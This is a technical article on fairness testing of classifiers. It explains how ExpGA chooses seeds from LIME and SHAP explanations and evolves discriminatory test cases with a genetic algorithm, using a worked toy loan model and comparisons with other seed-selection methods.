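# Genetic algorithms for fairness testing: choosing seeds from local explanations and generating discriminatory test cases

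## Individual discrimination and how a test searches for it

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing. A tester runs a decision-making program on chosen inputs to find out whether its decisions depend on a protected attribute, a feature such as sex, race or age that should not by itself change a decision. Most of these programs are machine-learning classifiers, like those that banks use to approve loans and courts use to score defendants. In the basic test, the tester changes only the protected attribute in one person's record and checks whether the decision changes.

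For many models, few records fail this test, so a tester who picks inputs at random wastes most of the effort. Researchers have therefore built generators that search for failing records. Some start from records where an explanation tool assigns weight to the protected attribute, then use a genetic algorithm to produce variations of them. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExpGA, the best known of these generators.

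### The definition

An input consists of a protected attribute a and all other features x, and f(x, a) is the class that the model predicts. The input is a discriminatory instance if some other value a′ of the protected attribute gives f(x, a′) ≠ f(x, a). Papers usually call this an "individual discriminatory instance", or IDI, a term still used in *Fairness Invariants* (2026). In an example from Du and Chen's *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025), an income classifier predicts that a 23-year-old earns below $50,000 a year. Changing the age to 33, while keeping relationship status, type of employer and occupation the same, changes the prediction to above $50,000.

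*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) treats discrimination as a causal relation between an input and an output, which need not be bad. An effect of age on income, for example, may be reasonable. Whoever runs the test must decide which attributes to protect, but does not need an oracle, the software tester's term for a source of correct answers. The test only compares the two outputs, so nobody has to know whether the 23-year-old really earns $50,000.

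Papers vary the definition in two ways. Some replace "the class differs" with "the output differs by more than a threshold", where the user sets the threshold. This version also covers models that return a number. Papers also differ on what "nothing else" means. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), separates causal fairness, where the tester changes only the protected attribute, from counterfactual fairness, where features that causally depend on it change too. If a record lists someone as a husband, changing only the person's sex leaves a record that makes little sense, so *Fairness Invariants* updates dependent features along with the protected one. Most generators, including ExpGA's tabular version, change only the protected attribute, because counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of the data, which testers seldom have.

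### A toy loan model

A model small enough to check by hand will make the later arguments concrete. Each applicant has a sex s (0 or 1), a marital status m (1 if married), an education level e and a level of working hours h, the last two running from 0 to 9. The model computes a score

z = 0.6e + 0.4h − 5 + 1.2·s·m

and turns it into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). It approves the loan if z ≥ 0, which is the same as a probability of at least one half.

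Sex affects the score only through the product s·m, so it makes no difference to unmarried applicants and adds 1.2 to the score of married applicants with s = 1. For example, a married applicant with e = 5, h = 3 and s = 0 has a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31, so the bank refuses. Changing s to 1 raises the score to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, so the bank approves. Both inputs are discriminatory instances.

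In general, a married profile is discriminatory when its score is below zero without the bonus and at least zero with it, that is, when −1.2 ≤ 0.6e + 0.4h − 5 < 0. Multiplying by 5 and rearranging gives 19 ≤ 3e + 2h ≤ 24, since e and h are whole numbers. Education levels 1 to 8 have 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 values of h that satisfy this, and levels 0 and 9 have none, which makes 20 discriminatory profiles. Leaving sex aside, there are 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 profiles, so 10% of them are discriminatory.

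This 10% is the prevalence, the share of a stated population of inputs that is discriminatory. It treats all 200 profiles as equally likely. If four applicants in five were married, with education and hours still spread evenly, the prevalence would be 16% for the same model. Galhotra and colleagues also distinguish discrimination over all possible inputs from discrimination over the inputs a particular user will encounter, such as a bank's own customers.

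Group fairness is a different criterion. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires every group to receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. In the toy model, 43% of profiles with s = 0 get the loan and 53% of those with s = 1, a gap of ten percentage points that a group test would also detect. But a group test can miss discrimination when opposite biases cancel in the average, as Galhotra and colleagues show with a loan program of their own. Suppose the bonus of 1.2 goes to married applicants with s = 1 and to unmarried applicants with s = 0. Each sex now has an approval rate of 53%, so statistical parity holds exactly, yet the number of discriminatory profiles has doubled to 40.

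An individual test can also miss disparities between groups. A model that does not take the protected attribute as an input has no discriminatory instances by construction, but it can still reject one group more often because of a correlated feature. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, mention zip code as a stand-in for race. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that searches for discriminatory instances typically establish that such instances exist, whereas a statistical test attaches a significance level to a disparity between groups. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

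### Why a tester has to search

The toy model has 400 possible inputs, counting both sexes, so a tester can try them all. Du and Chen list the number of possible inputs for eight datasets common in fairness research. The smallest, Law School, has 9.2 million. Adult, a census dataset, has 4.81 billion, and KDD, a larger census extract with 19 features in their version, has 4.13 × 10^15.

The time needed to test every possible input depends on how fast the model answers. Fan and colleagues tested 491,323 inputs in one hour-long run on census data, and that hour included the overhead of their own search. At that pace, testing every input would take about 19 hours for Law School, a little over a year for Adult, and some 960,000 years for KDD. A tester with a fast local copy of the model could therefore test every input in the smallest spaces, but doing so is intractable for the largest spaces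 and for most models that can be reached only through a metered or slow interface. The existing records do not help much either, because the 45,222 usable records in Adult cover at most one in 100,000 possible inputs.

Formal verification is the main alternative to trying inputs. A constraint solver takes a mathematical description of the model and either produces a discriminatory pair or proves that none exists. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapt Dijkstra's remark on testing, writing that a test can show that discrimination is present but never that it is absent. Only a proof can show its absence, and proofs require a lot of computation as the model and the fairness property grow. The amount of computation is already manageable for some types of model. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that captures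 the whole set of counterexamples for models built from decision trees, without going through the inputs one at a time.

Verification needs white-box access, where the tester can read the model's internals, such as its weights, gradients and neuron activations. Many testers have only black-box access, where they can just send inputs and read outputs. Some black-box models return only predicted classes, while others also return predicted probabilities. Classes are enough to check whether an input is discriminatory, but ExpGA also needs the probabilities, for a reason explained below with genetic algorithms.

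### Seeds, a global phase and a local phase

Most generators share a two-phase scheme that Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) set out for their tool Aequitas in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*. A global phase looks for starting points, called seeds, spread across the input space. A local phase then searches near the seeds for further discriminatory instances. Aequitas uses discriminatory instances found by random sampling as its seeds, but a seed need not be discriminatory. ExpGA uses records in which the protected attribute ranks high in an explanation of the model's prediction. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 studies, and several of the tools it describes are Aequitas with one phase replaced.

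The global phase is easy when discriminatory instances are common. If a share p of all inputs is discriminatory, the chance of finding at least one in n random draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the toy model's 10%, 44 draws give a 99% chance. The same chance takes 459 draws at a prevalence of 1% and about 4.6 million at one in a million. A tester therefore gains more from a better rule than choosing seeds at random when discriminatory instances are rarer.

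The local phase is based on the assumption that a discriminatory instance has others close by. Udeshi and colleagues justify this by robustness, the tendency of a model's output to change little when its input changes little. If a model refuses one member of a pair and approves the other, making the same small change to both will probably leave both decisions as they were, so the new pair will also be discriminatory.

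In the toy model, there are 76 ways to start from one of the 20 discriminatory profiles and change education or hours by one level, up or down, while staying within the range from 0 to 9. Of these steps, 44 (58%) end at another discriminatory profile. A random draw finds one 10% of the time, so the local phase begins with a success rate nearly six times as high.

The advantage depends on how large the bias is relative to the step. Sex shifts the toy score by 1.2, while one level of hours shifts it by 0.4 and one level of education by 0.6, so a single step often stays inside the band. If the sex bonus is reduced from 1.2 to 0.3, only four profiles remain discriminatory, those with 3e + 2h = 24. No two of them are one step apart, so a search that moved one level at a time from any of them would find no discriminatory profile at the next position, although the nearest is only two levels of education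 and three of hours away. Robustness makes clustering likely where a model's bias is strong but doesn't guarantee it where the bias is slight. In that case, a generator that can change several features at once has an advantage.

The clustering also affects how to read a generator's results. The standard measure is the success rate, which is the number of discriminatory instances found divided by the number of inputs the generator tested. A high success rate shows that the generator searched where discriminatory instances are concentrated, but it doesn't measure their prevalence. In the original toy model, a local search could easily have a success rate above 50% even though the prevalence is 10%.

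### What a genetic algorithm does

A genetic algorithm is a search method whose terms come from evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, here input records, and scores each one with a fitness function, whose value the search tries to increase. It then repeats three operations. Selection draws records for the next generation, with fitter records more likely to be chosen. Crossover swaps some features between two records. Mutation occasionally changes a feature at random, which keeps the population from concentrating too early in one region. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the result is good enough.

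For fairness testing, the natural fitness is the change in predicted probability when the protected attribute changes, so ExpGA needs probabilities. With only predicted classes, every input that is not yet discriminatory would score zero, and selection could not favor inputs that are close to being discriminatory over those that are far from it.

In the toy model, crossover can produce discriminatory records from parents that are not discriminatory. Suppose one married applicant has e = 2 and h = 1, and another has e = 7 and h = 8. The bank refuses the first and approves the second whatever their sex, so neither is discriminatory. Flipping sex changes their probabilities by only 0.07 and 0.06. Swapping their hours gives two new records, one with e = 2 and h = 8 and the other with e = 7 and h = 1. Both are discriminatory, and each has a fitness of 0.29, about the highest value this model allows.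 A single one-level change to either parent could not have produced either record. The example favours crossover because both parents are married. If one had been unmarried, its fitness would have been zero and selection would probably have dropped it before any swap.

Fitness is related to discrimination but does not establish it, because a large shift in probability may leave the decision the same. A shift from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the decision, although the much larger shift from 0.02 to 0.30 does not. A generator therefore uses fitness to guide the search, but it still has to compare each candidate's predicted classes before counting it as discriminatory.

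### What LIME and SHAP compute

A local explanation ranks features by their influence on the model's output for one input. ExpGA uses LIME and SHAP to produce these rankings, and both tools work with black-box access.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a model's prediction for one input, LIME generates many random variations of that input and asks the model for its output on each. It weights each variation by exp(−D²/σ²), which shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how local the explanation is. LIME then fits a linear model to these outputs by minimising the weighted squared error, keeping only a small number of features. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this linear approximation can be poor where the original model is strongly curved even close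 to the input. LIME needs a moderate amount of computation. With 5,000 variations, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If an applicant's features are revealed one by one, the best guess of the model's output starts at the model's average output, changes with each feature, and ends at the actual output. How much a feature changes the guess can depend on the order, so SHAP averages its effect over all possible orders. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's output and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division satisfies that requirement and two other modest ones. Because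 the number of orders grows rapidly with the number of features, they also give an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which estimates the contributions with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

We can compute the exact SHAP values for the toy model. The married applicant with s = 1, e = 5 and h = 3 scores 0.4, while the average over all inputs is −0.2. Education contributes +0.3 and hours −0.6. Sex contributes +0.3 if SHAP reveals it before marital status and +0.6 if after, so it gets the average, +0.45, and marital status gets the same. The four contributions sum to 0.6, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Ranked by absolute value, hours come first, and sex and marital status tie for second.

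If the same applicant is unmarried, the contribution of sex falls to +0.15 but not to zero, even though flipping sex would no longer change the output. This is because SHAP averages over the orders in which features are added, and sex still contributes in those where it is added before marital status. A ranking of this kind can therefore suggest where discriminatory instances may lie, but the flip test has to confirm them.

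### The usual datasets

Nearly all the experiments in this field train models on a handful of public datasets.

- Census, also called Adult or Census Income, holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex, race and age as the protected attributes.
- German Credit holds 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, labelled as good or bad risks, with sex and age protected.
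- Bank, or Bank Marketing, holds 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and the task is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit, usually with age protected.
- COMPAS holds 7,214 records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years, with race and sex protected.
- LSAC, or Law School, holds 20,798 records of law students from 1991, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam, with race and sex protected.

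The sizes come from Le Quy and colleagues, and individual experiments often use fewer records. For instance, Fan and colleagues use 32,561 records from Census and 600 from German Credit.

The choice of datasets has changed little. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit in the research it surveyed, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also found these three the most used. All three have known faults. The $50,000 income threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and measured fairness is sensitive to it. The labels in COMPAS record new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends.

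German Credit poses the most awkward problem for a fairness tester because its popular release stores sex and marital status in a single column, and one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* concludes that nobody can recover an applicant's sex from this column. A generator can still change the column's value and count the decisions that change. That count accurately measures the model's response to the column, but it may have nothing to do with sex.

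## Choosing seeds from local explanations

ExpGA takes its seeds from existing records, normally the model's training data. In experiments on tabular data, Fan and colleagues started with 1,000 random records from Census or Bank, or with all 600 from German Credit. A filter based on local explanations then selects which of these records go on to the genetic algorithm.

### The filter step by step

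The tester supplies the records, the model, the protected attribute, an explanation tool, a target number of seeds and a threshold ε. For each record in turn, ExpGA

1. gets the model's predicted class,
2. runs the explanation tool on that prediction,
3. finds the rank of the protected attribute, where 1 is the most influential feature, and
4. adds the record to the seeds if the rank meets ε.

ExpGA stops looking for seeds once it has the target number. Text has no column for the protected attribute, so for text data ExpGA looks at the ranks of words related to that attribute, called sensitive words.

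ExpGA takes the first records that meet the threshold, so the order of the records matters. A record in which sex ranks first gets no priority over one in which it only just qualifies. The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. In the pseudocode the rank must be below ε, but in the worked example a threshold of 2 accepts records in which the attribute ranks second. The figures below use the worked example's rule, which accepts more records.

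ExpGA uses LIME by default for tabular data. Fan and colleagues chose it because two earlier studies found it performed best on such data. Both studies come from computer security, one of them on Android malware, so it isn't obvious that their result carries over to unfair decisions.

### What a high rank shows

The filter rests on Fan and colleagues' assumption that the protected attribute ranks relatively high when a decision is discriminatory, so that a slight change to it could change the predicted class. They expect the other features to jointly dominate a decision that is not discriminatory.

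In the toy loan model, sex can change the decision only for married applicants. An ideal explanation would give sex no weight for unmarried applicants and a large weight for married ones, so the filter would keep only the married ones. This filtering alone would double the share of discriminatory profiles from 10% to 20%, because all 20 are among the 100 married profiles.

LIME blurs this distinction because it changes marital status as well as sex when it generates variations, so some variations of an unmarried applicant are married, and sex affects their scores. How much this matters depends on how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance. Suppose LIME sets sex and marital status by coin toss, and each change from the original divides a variation's weight by four. Married variations then carry 20% of the total weight around an unmarried applicant and 80% around a married one. If LIME explains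 the score, the coefficient of sex is 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 for the unmarried applicant and 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the married one. A level of education is worth 0.6 and a level of hours 0.4, so sex ranks at the top for the married applicant and at the bottom for the unmarried one, and the filter still works. But if LIME weighted all variations equally, the coefficient of sex would be 0.6 for both applicants and their rankings would be identical.

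SHAP's rankings also depend on the applicant's education and hours, which makes the trade-off between the number of seeds and their quality easier to see. The table below covers the 200 profiles with s = 1. It uses exact SHAP values for the score and ranks sex above any feature it ties with.

| Required rank of sex | Profiles kept | Already discriminatory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 75% |
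| First or second | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Top three | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Any | 200 | 20 | 10% |

With the strictest threshold, three of the four seeds are already discriminatory. Also accepting applicants for whom the protected attribute ranks second in the local explanation gives nine times as many seeds, but they are no more likely to be discriminatory than married applicants in general.

Even the 75% is partly luck, because an average applicant in this model happens to be close to the approval threshold. Sex ranks first when education and hours are both close to average and so contribute little. If the constant in the score were −2 instead of −5, the bank would approve most applicants. Sex would still rank first for the same four profiles, but none of them would be discriminatory. The ranking shows how much sex matters compared with the other features, but an instance also has to be close to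 the threshold to be discriminatory. The genetic algorithm has to move the seeds there by changing features other than sex.

### Setting the threshold

To set ε, Fan and colleagues explain the predictions for 100 random records and sort the records by the rank of the protected attribute. They use the 20th record's rank as the threshold, so about a fifth of all records should qualify, or roughly 200 of the 1,000 from Census. The share is approximate because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and ties can raise the share further.

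The resulting thresholds are loose. The value of ε is 7 out of 13 features on Census, 14 out of 20 on German Credit, and 9 out of 16 on Bank. A record can therefore qualify even if 6 features on Census, 13 on German Credit, or 8 on Bank influence the prediction more than the protected attribute does. If the attribute's rank were random, 54% of Census records, 70% of German Credit records, and 56% of Bank records would qualify. Only about 20% do, so the protected attribute must usually rank near the bottom in these models. ExpGA's seeds are records in which it ranks higher than usual, though not necessarily high among all features.

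Fan and colleagues describe the same trade-off as in the toy model. A larger ε gives more seeds, but the protected attribute matters less in them, while a smaller ε gives better seeds but perhaps too few for an efficient search. They report results for only one ε per dataset, so it is hard to know how much the choice matters. They also list the same ε for every protected attribute within a dataset, three in Census and two in German Credit. Sex, race and age may rank differently, so a tester with new data would do better to set ε separately for each.

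### The cost of explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues report a timing for LIME with 5,000 variations per record. At that setting, explaining 1,000 records takes five million queries. In the hour-long Census run mentioned earlier, which tested for sex discrimination, checking both versions of every input takes just under a million queries. The explanations could therefore need about five times as many queries as the tests. Fan and colleagues don't state how many variations they used. They also leave the explanation queries out of the success rate, which counts only the inputs that ExpGA checks for discrimination.

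This matters a great deal if the model's owner charges for each query or limits the number of queries, but it may not matter much to a tester with a local copy of the model.

A tester can measure how much the protected attribute influences a single prediction by changing the attribute and recording how far the predicted probability moves. This takes far less computation than a local explanation, requiring two queries for sex, and nine for age if the dataset divides it into nine bands. In the toy model, the result is exactly zero for every unmarried applicant. ExpGA already computes this number as the fitness in its genetic algorithm, but only after the explanations have filtered the records.

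One possible advantage of an explanation is that it covers a neighbourhood, so it could pick out a record whose own decision doesn't depend on sex but whose neighbours' decisions do. It's unclear whether this justifies thousands of extra queries per record, because Fan and colleagues don't compare the explanations with the simple change in probability.

### Random seeds, clusters and a second model

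The simplest alternative is to choose seeds at random, as Aequitas does. Several later generators get more varied seeds by dividing the records into clusters of similar people and taking one from each cluster in turn. They include SG, which derives its test inputs from a decision tree that imitates the model, and ADF and EIDIG, which follow the gradients of a neural network. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) reports that 600 tests found 45 discriminatory instances when the generator took seeds from the clusters in turn, and 35 when it did not. This difference could easily be due to chance.

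*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) proposes I&D, a method that takes the model into account, unlike random sampling and clustering. I&D changes the protected attribute in every training record and leaves the other features and the labels unchanged. If the attribute has two values, I&D swaps them; otherwise, it picks a new value at random. It then trains a second model, with the same structure and settings as the original, on the altered data and runs both models on every record. Where their predictions differ, it checks whether the record is discriminatory.

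The toy model shows why this should work. A second model trained on swapped data would give the bonus to married applicants with s = 0. For any married applicant, only one of the two models would then give the bonus, so their outputs would differ on exactly the discriminatory profiles. Real models also differ for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute, so I&D still needs the check.

Unlike ExpGA, I&D uses SHAP values to cluster discriminatory records it already has, then takes seeds from each cluster in turn. The model weighs features similarly for records in the same cluster, so the seeds should cover different reasons for discrimination. Ma and colleagues tested this step by leaving out the clustering, and more discriminatory instances remained in the retrained models.

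Ma and colleagues compared the methods by choosing 1,000 seeds with each, for seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. On average, 4.1% of the random seeds were already discriminatory, compared with 11.2% of the seeds from clustering and 41.5% of those from I&D. The results varied widely across the combinations. For sex in Census, the shares were 0.7% with random sampling, 4.9% with clustering and 35.5% with I&D. For race in COMPAS, clustering came close to I&D, with 25.8% against 31.0%, but on Bank it did no better than random sampling. The I&D figures presumably describe the records on which the two models disagree, before the check removes any, since confirmed instances alone would give 100%.

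Ma and colleagues then replaced the usual seeds of four generators with seeds from I&D. Each generator could use up to 100 seeds. The table gives the average number of discriminatory instances each generator found.

| Generator | Usual seeds | I&D seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 | 26 times as many |
| SG | 371 | 415 | +12% |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 | +17% |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 | +38% |
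| Average | 1,803 | 3,038 | +68% |

Aequitas accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain, which makes sense because it was the only generator that began with random seeds. At a rate of 4.1%, about four of its 100 seeds would have been discriminatory, whereas with I&D all 100 can be. The gain for the other three generators together is 26%, so better seeds help most when the rest of the generator does little to make up for bad ones. Ma and colleagues did not test I&D with ExpGA.

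I&D also requires the tester to have the training data and be able to train a model with the same structure and settings. This is more than its description as a black-box method suggests, and it rules out many audits by outsiders. Choosing 1,000 seeds takes 2.7 seconds on average, but the tester may have to train this second model first.

The test from the previous section on costs is also an obvious alternative for finding seeds. It changes the protected attribute in every existing record and keeps the records whose predicted class changes, so it needs no second model or explanation. For sex in Census, this would take about 65,000 queries for 32,561 records. If 0.7% of the records are discriminatory, the test would give around 230 confirmed seeds, more than twice the number that the generators used in this experiment.

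### Ranking seeds by how much they will yield

Some seeds lead to many more discriminatory instances than others, so a seed's value depends only partly on whether it is already discriminatory. In *FIPSER* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three random seeds on a heart disease dataset, with age as the protected attribute, led to 0, 1,707 and 6,468 instances. On a diabetes dataset, three seeds led to about 6,000 each. A tester limited to 100 seeds could therefore gain a lot from choosing them well on the heart disease dataset, but almost nothing on the diabetes dataset.

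FIPSER is a method for ranking the records in advance. It gives each record two scores:

- Perturbation potential estimates how easily a change to the protected attribute could change the prediction. FIPSER computes it from the gradient of the model's output with respect to that attribute, and lowers it if the attribute has little room to move before it reaches the end of its range.
- The outlier score is the record's average distance from all other records. FIPSER measures this distance using both the record's features and the activations of the model's neurons, and gives more weight to those that affect the output most.

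FIPSER groups the records by perturbation potential, puts the groups with the highest potential first, and sorts the records within each group by outlier score. Chen and colleagues argue that outliers tend to be near the decision boundary, where small changes can alter the prediction. This is plausible but not guaranteed. In the toy model, the applicants with the most extreme education and hours are the furthest from the boundary.

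Chen and colleagues tested FIPSER on 22 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using 100 seeds each time. They combined it with the white-box generators ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE. With FIPSER's seeds, the generators found on average 46.5% more discriminatory instances than with random seeds and 48.3% more than with clustering. The gain over random seeds ranged from 9% for NeuronFair, which could already use almost every seed, to 88% for EIDIG. But for sex in COMPAS, EIDIG found fewer instances from FIPSER's seeds (8,190) than from random seeds (8,576). Ranking the records added less than 1% to the running time.

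These results cast doubt on clustering. Ma and colleagues found that it nearly tripled the share of seeds that were already discriminatory, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it sometimes led to fewer discriminatory instances than random sampling. The findings are compatible because Ma and colleagues measured the seeds, while Chen and colleagues measured what the generators produced from them, on different models and mostly different datasets. Together, they show that a higher share of discriminatory seeds does not necessarily lead to more discriminatory instances.

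FIPSER's perturbation potential is the measure most similar to ExpGA's filter, since both favour records in which the protected attribute influences the prediction. FIPSER's success is only weak evidence that this signal is useful, because Chen and colleagues report no results for either score alone and did not test FIPSER with ExpGA. FIPSER also needs white-box access to a neural network, so it cannot replace explanations for a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs.

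### The missing comparison

Fan and colleagues tested what the genetic algorithm contributes by replacing it with random exploration while keeping the same seeds. The success rate fell to 6% or less, and finding each discriminatory instance took six times as long. But they report no test that kept the genetic algorithm and used random seeds. Their results therefore show that ExpGA as a whole works well and that the genetic algorithm is essential to it, but not that the explanations help.

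The low success rate without the genetic algorithm could suggest that local explanations help little in choosing seeds. If the chosen seeds were in regions full of discriminatory instances, random exploration around them should have found many. Later work gives further reason for doubt. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that ExpGA's first phase provides too few high-quality seeds, and the 2026 tool *ChiGA* starts its genetic algorithm from random inputs instead of using local explanations.

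A fair experiment would run the same genetic algorithm from three sets of seeds: records that ExpGA's filter selects, random records, and records in which changing the protected attribute shifts the model's predicted probability most. Each run would get the same number of queries, counting those LIME uses. Without such a comparison, a tester with a limited number of queries has little reason to use most of them on explanations.

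### When explanations are wrong

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are imperfect and that missing the protected attribute could lower the quality of the seeds. One source of error in LIME is that it generates variations at random, so explaining the same prediction twice can produce two different rankings. ExpGA's loose thresholds probably make this worse, because features in the middle of a ranking often have small, similar weights, and a little noise can swap them. A tester can measure the problem by explaining the same 100 records twice and counting how many qualify as seeds only once.

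An explanation can also be stable and still mislead, like the SHAP value of sex for an unmarried applicant in the toy model. More generally, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, cite a 2024 paper by Marques-Silva and Huang for the finding that Shapley values can give too much importance to irrelevant features. In their own work on group fairness, they compute five related measures and use the majority result. A seed filter could do the same, though it would need more computation. None of these papers measures how many useful seeds ExpGA loses because of bad explanations.

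If an explanation overstates the protected attribute's influence, ExpGA wastes effort on a poor seed, but it doesn't report a false discriminatory instance, because it still compares the predicted classes. If explanations understate that influence throughout some part of the input space, that part gets no seeds. The genetic algorithm may never reach it, and the tester may take the lack of findings there as a sign of fairness. A model's owner can also deliberately make explanations understate a protected attribute's influence, so a tester who doesn't trust the owner should include some seeds chosen at random, without using explanations.

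## Evolving discriminatory offspring

ExpGA uses explanations only to choose its seeds. On tabular data, it then puts all the seeds into one population, and a genetic algorithm recombines and alters them for a user-set number of rounds. ExpGA tests every record in each new population and keeps a list of the discriminatory ones.

### One round of the loop

To score a record x, ExpGA makes two copies, x′ and x″, which have different values of the protected attribute and otherwise match x. The fitness of x is the difference between the probabilities that the model gives the two copies for the same class:

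fitness(x) = |P(x′) − P(x″)|

In each round, ExpGA then

1. selects a new population of the same size, where a record's chance of being drawn equals its share of the total fitness,
2. pairs records at random and exchanges a fragment between them, which is a run of neighbouring features,
3. mutates some of the unprotected features, replacing a category with another from the same column and a number with another number, and
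4. compares the predicted classes of each record's two copies, and adds the record to the list if they differ and it is not there already.

Selection must be able to draw the same record more than once, because otherwise a new population of the same size would contain the same records as the old one.

The fitness calculation and the final check use the same two copies of a record, so when the protected attribute has two values, two queries per record are enough for both. A fragment may include the protected attribute without harm because ExpGA overwrites that attribute in both copies. Column order matters because two features at opposite ends of a record can only move together if everything between them moves too.

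Based on experience, Fan and colleagues set the crossover rate to 0.9 and the mutation rate to 0.05 for all three tabular datasets. The crossover rate is the chance that a pair exchanges a fragment, and the mutation rate is the chance that any one unprotected feature changes. A Census record has 12 unprotected features, so mutation changes 0.6 of them on average and leaves 54% of records unchanged. Most new records therefore come from crossover.

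### One generation, worked by hand

In the toy loan model, parents A and B are both married applicants. A has education 3 and hours 3, and B has education 6 and hours 6. The bank refuses A and approves B whatever their sex, so neither is discriminatory. The table shows both parents and the two offspring they produce by swapping education levels.

| Applicant | Education | Hours | Approval if s = 0 | Approval if s = 1 | Fitness | Discriminatory |
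|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 3 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.191 | No |
| Parent B | 6 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.900 | 0.169 | No |
| Offspring 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.450 | 0.731 | 0.281 | Yes |
| Offspring 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.310 | 0.599 | 0.289 | Yes |

The parents' fitness adds up to 0.360, so each draw picks A 53% of the time and B 47% of the time. In a population of two, selection keeps both parents only about half the time. Otherwise it draws the same parent twice, and crossover has nothing to exchange. If selection keeps both and crossover swaps their education levels, mutation leaves both offspring unchanged about three times in four. The check then shows that the model refuses each offspring when s = 0 and approves it when s = 1.

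A married profile is discriminatory when 3e + 2h is between 19 and 24. Parent A's sum of 15 is too low, and parent B's sum of 30 is too high. Swapping their education values keeps the combined total at 45, but here it divides the total more evenly, into 24 and 21. Recombination has moved both records towards the decision boundary from opposite sides.

Fitness measures how strongly the model's output depends on sex. It doesn't show that A needs a higher score and B a lower one. In this model, fitness also favours records near the boundary, because the bonus of 1.2 changes the probability most when the score is close to zero. Every discriminatory profile is therefore at least as fit as every non-discriminatory one. This may not hold for models with a more complicated shape.

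Crossover can also produce offspring that are less fit than their parents. A married applicant with e = 9 and h = 0 has a sum of 27, and one with e = 0 and h = 9 has a sum of 18, so both are just outside the band. If they swap education, the offspring have sums of 0 and 45, the most extreme in the model. Their fitness is below 0.02, while their parents' was above 0.23, so the next round of selection will probably drop them.

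In a larger population, selection can raise the share of discriminatory records and crossover can lower it. Suppose the population contains all 200 profiles in equal numbers, so that 10% of the records are discriminatory. One round of selection removes every unmarried applicant, because their fitness is zero, and raises the discriminatory share to 34%. If every record then swaps its education level with a random partner, the share falls to 23%, because the selected records tend to combine high education with low hours or the reverse, and the swaps break up these combinations.

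Finding new instances requires accepting that loss. Selection only copies records, so without crossover or mutation ExpGA would keep redrawing instances it already had.

### What the genetic algorithm contributes

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues mentioned earlier, ExpGA had success rates between 18% and 90% across three types of model. When random exploration from the same seeds replaced the genetic algorithm, success rates were at most 6% and the search took about six times as long per instance.

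This is good evidence that the loop as a whole matters, but it doesn't show which part is responsible, because the experiment removed the fitness function, selection, crossover and mutation all at once. In the toy population above, selection alone raised the discriminatory share and crossover lowered it, so tests that removed one operator at a time could give surprising results.

The result also depends on what "random exploration" means. Changing every feature at random would discard what made a seed useful, while changing one feature by one level would keep most of it. Small random steps can be very effective from the right starting point. GRFT, a tool by Quan and colleagues, finds most of its discriminatory instances this way on ordinary models, although it starts from records it has already confirmed as discriminatory.

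A genetic algorithm depends on its seeds because selection can only amplify differences already in the population. *Detailed Experimental Results*, a set of tables that accompanies GRFT, includes results for models repaired to make them fairer. On one set of these models, ExpGA's first phase found one discriminatory instance on average, compared with 486 for GRFT's. Quan and colleagues conclude that such a poor start makes ExpGA's genetic algorithm ineffective. Testers should therefore rely less on the genetic algorithm to make up for weak seeds when a model is already fairer.

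### Attributes with more than two values

ExpGA's fitness function compares two values of the protected attribute. This is enough for sex, which these datasets record as one of two values, but age may have nine bands, and no band has an obvious counterpart to compare it with. Two later tools use all the values.

- GRFT adds up the differences between the record's current output and its output under every alternative value, Σₖ ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖₁, where xₖ is the record with the k-th alternative and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences across the model's outputs.
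- *ChiGA* takes the largest difference in predicted probability across all the values.

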